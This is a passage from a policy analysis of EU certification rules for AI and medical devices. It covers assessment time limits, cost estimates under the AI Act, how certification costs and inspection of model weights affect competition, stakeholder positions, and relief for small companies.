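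Data on fees are scarce. At the end of 2025, only 16 of 53 notified bodies had a system that could report what their certifications cost.

### What Implementing Regulation 2026/977 changes

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* sets time limits for medical device assessments under contracts signed from 25 February 2027. A notified body has 30 days to review the application and sign the contract. It then has 120 days to audit the quality management system, 90 days to assess the product, and a further 20 days to issue the certificate. The audit and product assessment normally run in parallel, which makes the total at most 170 days.

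The clock stops while the notified body waits for the manufacturer to answer questions or correct a fault, up to four times each for the audit and the product assessment, so the actual wait may be much longer. If a certificate now takes 13 to 18 months from the contract, and the notified body works on it for 42% of that time, it works for about 165 to 230 days. The new limit for the same steps is 140 days. Notified bodies would have to cut their working time by roughly 15% to 40%, but a manufacturer that takes nine months to answer questions would still add those nine months to its wait.

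The regulation doesn't cap fees, but it requires notified bodies to itemise their quotations, to warn the manufacturer before costs rise more than 10% above the estimate, and to publish the median cost of their assessments every year. The first reports are due by 30 April 2028. These reports should help small manufacturers most, since a company applying for its first certificate has no earlier bills to compare with its quotation.

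These rules cover medical devices that contain AI, but not biometric systems. They give a notified body little time to examine a model's weights. The body can pause the time limit while it waits for access, but not during the examination, and running out of time is not a sufficient reason to refuse a certificate. When renewing a certificate, the body may review only documents about changes, safety reports and risks, which leaves little room for a routine inspection of the weights.

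### What the AI Act is expected to cost

Most cost estimates go back to a 2021 study for the Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explains what the study's figures include. The Commission used the study in its impact assessment but left out the cost of a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff argued most companies making AI systems already had one. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats the totals from the impact assessment.

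| Estimate from 2021 | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | 17% on top of the cost of a high-risk system | A company that did none of the required work before |
| New quality management system | €193,000 to €330,000, then €71,400 a year | The whole company, not each product |
| Outside assessment | €16,800 to €23,000 | One system |
| Impact assessment, all providers | €100 to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification | High-risk systems, with harmonised standards available |

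The study put the outside assessment at 10% to 14% of development costs, which implies that the system costs about €165,000 to develop, and 17% of that is about €28,000. A company that already tests its system and documents the results would pay less.

The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, estimated in 2021 that the Act would cost European businesses much more, €31 billion over five years. CEPS objected that the Center had apparently applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Correcting this alone reduces the estimate to about €3 billion. But the Center was right that a small company without a quality management system faces a large bill, which the impact assessment's totals don't show.

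The Commission estimated that the 2026 amendment would save €297 to €433 million a year. Between half and three quarters of this, €223 million, came from no longer requiring companies to train their staff in AI, which is unrelated to conformity assessment. The final text of the law still requires companies to support their staff's AI literacy, so they may save less than estimated.

Waiting until standards were ready saved another €68 to €204 million. The Commission had asked companies how much more compliance would cost without standards, and calculated an average increase of 34%. That average seems to count the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Without them, it would be about 57%, and the saving would be €113 to €340 million. Neither result is reliable, because the published percentages could have come from as few as 15 respondents.

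The Commission also expected 1,250 small mid-cap companies, those just above the SME limit, to save €2,000 each on documentation. But its stated assumptions give only about 520 companies (41% of 38,000 small mid-caps use AI, a third of those develop it, and a tenth of those developers are affected).

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a different estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. Mills attributes it to the Commission but doesn't link to a document, and it matches neither the results that CEPS describes nor the Commission's calculations for the amendment. Mills applies it to systems already covered by product-safety and quality-management rules, so it presumably excludes the cost of a new quality management system. Because its origin is unknown, the estimate is not a reliable basis for a provider's budget.

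### The cost per customer

In rounded figures from the 2021 study, a provider certifying one system pays €260,000 for a new quality management system, €28,000 to meet the requirements and €20,000 for the outside assessment. The total of €308,000 comes to €6,160 per customer for a small provider with 50 customers and about €62 per customer for a large one with 5,000. A provider that already has a quality management system pays only €48,000.

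| | 50 customers | 5,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a new quality management system | €6,160 each | €62 each |
| Already has one | €960 each | €10 each |

The small provider is also more likely to need a new quality management system, so the realistic comparison may be €6,160 per sale against €10. If its product sells for €20,000, certification costs it 31% of the revenue from its first 50 sales. The gap is much smaller in medical AI, where device law already requires even small companies to have such a system.

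These amounts are calculated from estimates. Nobody knows how many AI companies would leave the market because of them. A large provider may pay more for an assessment if its product is more complicated, but the price hardly depends on how many copies a company sells, so any additional fixed cost puts small providers at a disadvantage.

### Other ways certification affects competition

The shortage of assessors for medical devices has been measured. AI will probably have a similar shortage, since certifiers are only beginning to qualify for biometric systems. Waiting can cost a small company more than the assessment. A start-up with one product and monthly expenses of €80,000 would spend €1.2 million during a 15-month wait, almost four times the €308,000 above. A large company can cover its expenses with income from other products while it waits, and an established one may be able to keep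 selling an older, exempt system.

The risk of exposing trade secrets is still theoretical, because no notified body has yet been able to use its right under the AI Act to see a model. Trade-secret law limits the risk but doesn't remove it. It is hard to say whether a leak would hurt small or large companies more. A small company's model may be its only valuable asset. A large developer would have to pay far more to replace its model, but it would still have its customers, data and computers. Protective measures such as enclaves add a fixed cost, which is a heavier burden for a small company.

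The risk that a model supplier will refuse access is an inference from the contracts and the law. The makers of Prof. Valmed obtained a certificate without GPT-4's weights, so lack of access isn't a barrier under today's device rules. If certifiers always had to see the weights, such a company could lose its product because its supplier refused access. The company could cite the supplier's duty to help, as described for the triage tool, but that probably wouldn't solve the problem quickly.

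A company that owns its model avoids this problem. If it also supplies the model to competitors, it could arrange access quickly for its own product and slowly for theirs. This advantage is plausible, but nobody has studied such a case under the AI Act.

Open weights could reduce the advantage of large developers. A small company that uses an open model doesn't need a supplier's consent either, and a leak of the original weights would do no harm because they are already public. The company still has to pay for the assessment, and whether open models would gain customers under such rules is untested.

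### If certifiers routinely inspected the weights

If certifiers inspected the weights in every assessment, rather than only as a last resort, the effect on a company would depend more on where it gets its model than on its size.

| | Documents, data and tests | Routine inspection of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with its own model | High fixed cost per customer | Higher still, and its main asset is at greater risk |
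| Small company using a closed model | Can be certified if it gets enough information | Needs its supplier's consent |
| Small company using an open model | Has to document a model it didn't train | Can easily show the weights |
| Large developer selling its own product | Low cost per customer | Slightly higher cost, and a leak would be expensive |
| Buyer | Some hidden faults may remain | Perhaps fewer hidden faults, but longer waits and fewer products |

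A regime based on documents is also burdensome. The queue for medical device certification built up mostly because of quality systems, technical files and missing information, even though nobody routinely inspected model weights. Routine inspections would add to that work and require specialists who are harder to find than ordinary auditors.

Suppose inspecting a product's weights costs €30,000, and 10 out of 100 products raise doubts in ordinary tests that only such an inspection could settle. Inspecting all 100 would cost €3 million, while inspecting only those 10 would cost €300,000. The €2.7 million difference could pay for many test photographs or patient cases. Spending it on inspecting the other 90 products would be worthwhile only if those inspections often found serious faults that nobody had reason to suspect. The auditing experiments described earlier don't show that they would,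 though the case for inspection is stronger when the concern is deliberate attacks on biometric systems.

Certification can also help small companies. A hospital can't easily judge an AI product, and without a certificate it trusts, it may choose a well-known brand. If 50 hospitals each spent €20,000 testing a start-up's product, the total would be €1 million, much of it spent repeating the same work. One good assessment costing €20,000 could replace most of that testing, though each hospital would still have to check how the product works with its own patients and staff.

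This benefit depends on how reliable the certificate is, and the PIP case shows that one based on documents and announced visits can be unreliable. After such a scandal, buyers may distrust even honest newcomers, while a large company can still rely on its reputation. Small companies therefore have a reason to support strict tests, even though the tests cost them more per customer.

### What companies and rights advocates want

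Medical technology companies mostly want simpler procedures. The head of the industry association MedTech Europe called the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise device law "a long-awaited and necessary step", according to MedTech Dive. The Commission expects the revision to save €3.3 billion a year.

Some manufacturers also want to be exempt from the AI Act's assessment procedure. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, argues that makers of machines, medical devices and radio equipment already follow strict safety rules and that there have been no "red flags" in these sectors. The PIP breast implant scandal is a major counterexample for medical devices, though it involved no AI and happened under the old rules. Lawmakers rejected the exemption for medical devices in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

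ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers and other small technology companies, supported postponing the high-risk rules until standards and guidance were available, but did not ask to end accountability for high-risk uses. It also wanted relief for growing companies, because suddenly facing the full obligations could discourage them from expanding in the EU.

Developers of large models have an interest in keeping their weights closed, as Google's 2021 lobbying against access to source code suggests. Testing inside enclaves, which Google has since tried, would suit them well because they already have the engineers and computers for it.

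The Italian think tank I-Com (2026) reported that many commenters on the proposed amendment feared it would harm fundamental rights, while others found the simplification too modest. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the savings estimates as simplistic and one-sided. That criticism seems fair, because the estimates include the cost of companies' paperwork but omit the harm to someone wrongly refused a loan or flagged by the police, as well as what honest companies lose if buyers stop trusting certificates.

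These positions mainly concern deadlines, duplicate procedures and the protection of rights, rather than the weights. A company can want fewer documents without objecting to an inspection, or the reverse.

### Relief for smaller companies

SMEs may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form that the Commission must provide. The 2026 amendment extended this kind of relief to small mid-caps, which Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* describes as companies with up to 750 people and up to €150 million in annual turnover. The Commission also proposed letting all SMEs, not just microenterprises, simplify parts of their quality management system. The Act requires lower assessment fees for smaller providers, in proportion to their size and market.

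The simplified form saves little money. The Commission's estimate of €2,000 per system is less than 1% of the €308,000 in the example above. Halving the fee for the outside assessment would save €10,000, or about 3%. A simpler quality management system could save much more, because that is the largest expense. Cutting its cost by a quarter would save €65,000.

The short form also doesn't relax the requirements for the system. A notified body can't reject a small company's file for using the form, but it can still ask for more evidence or tests. If the file leaves questions open, the company will have to answer them before the assessment can continue. Those gaps could also make the notified body more likely to request the weights, so a small company that wants to keep its model private may do better to attach its full test results to the short form.
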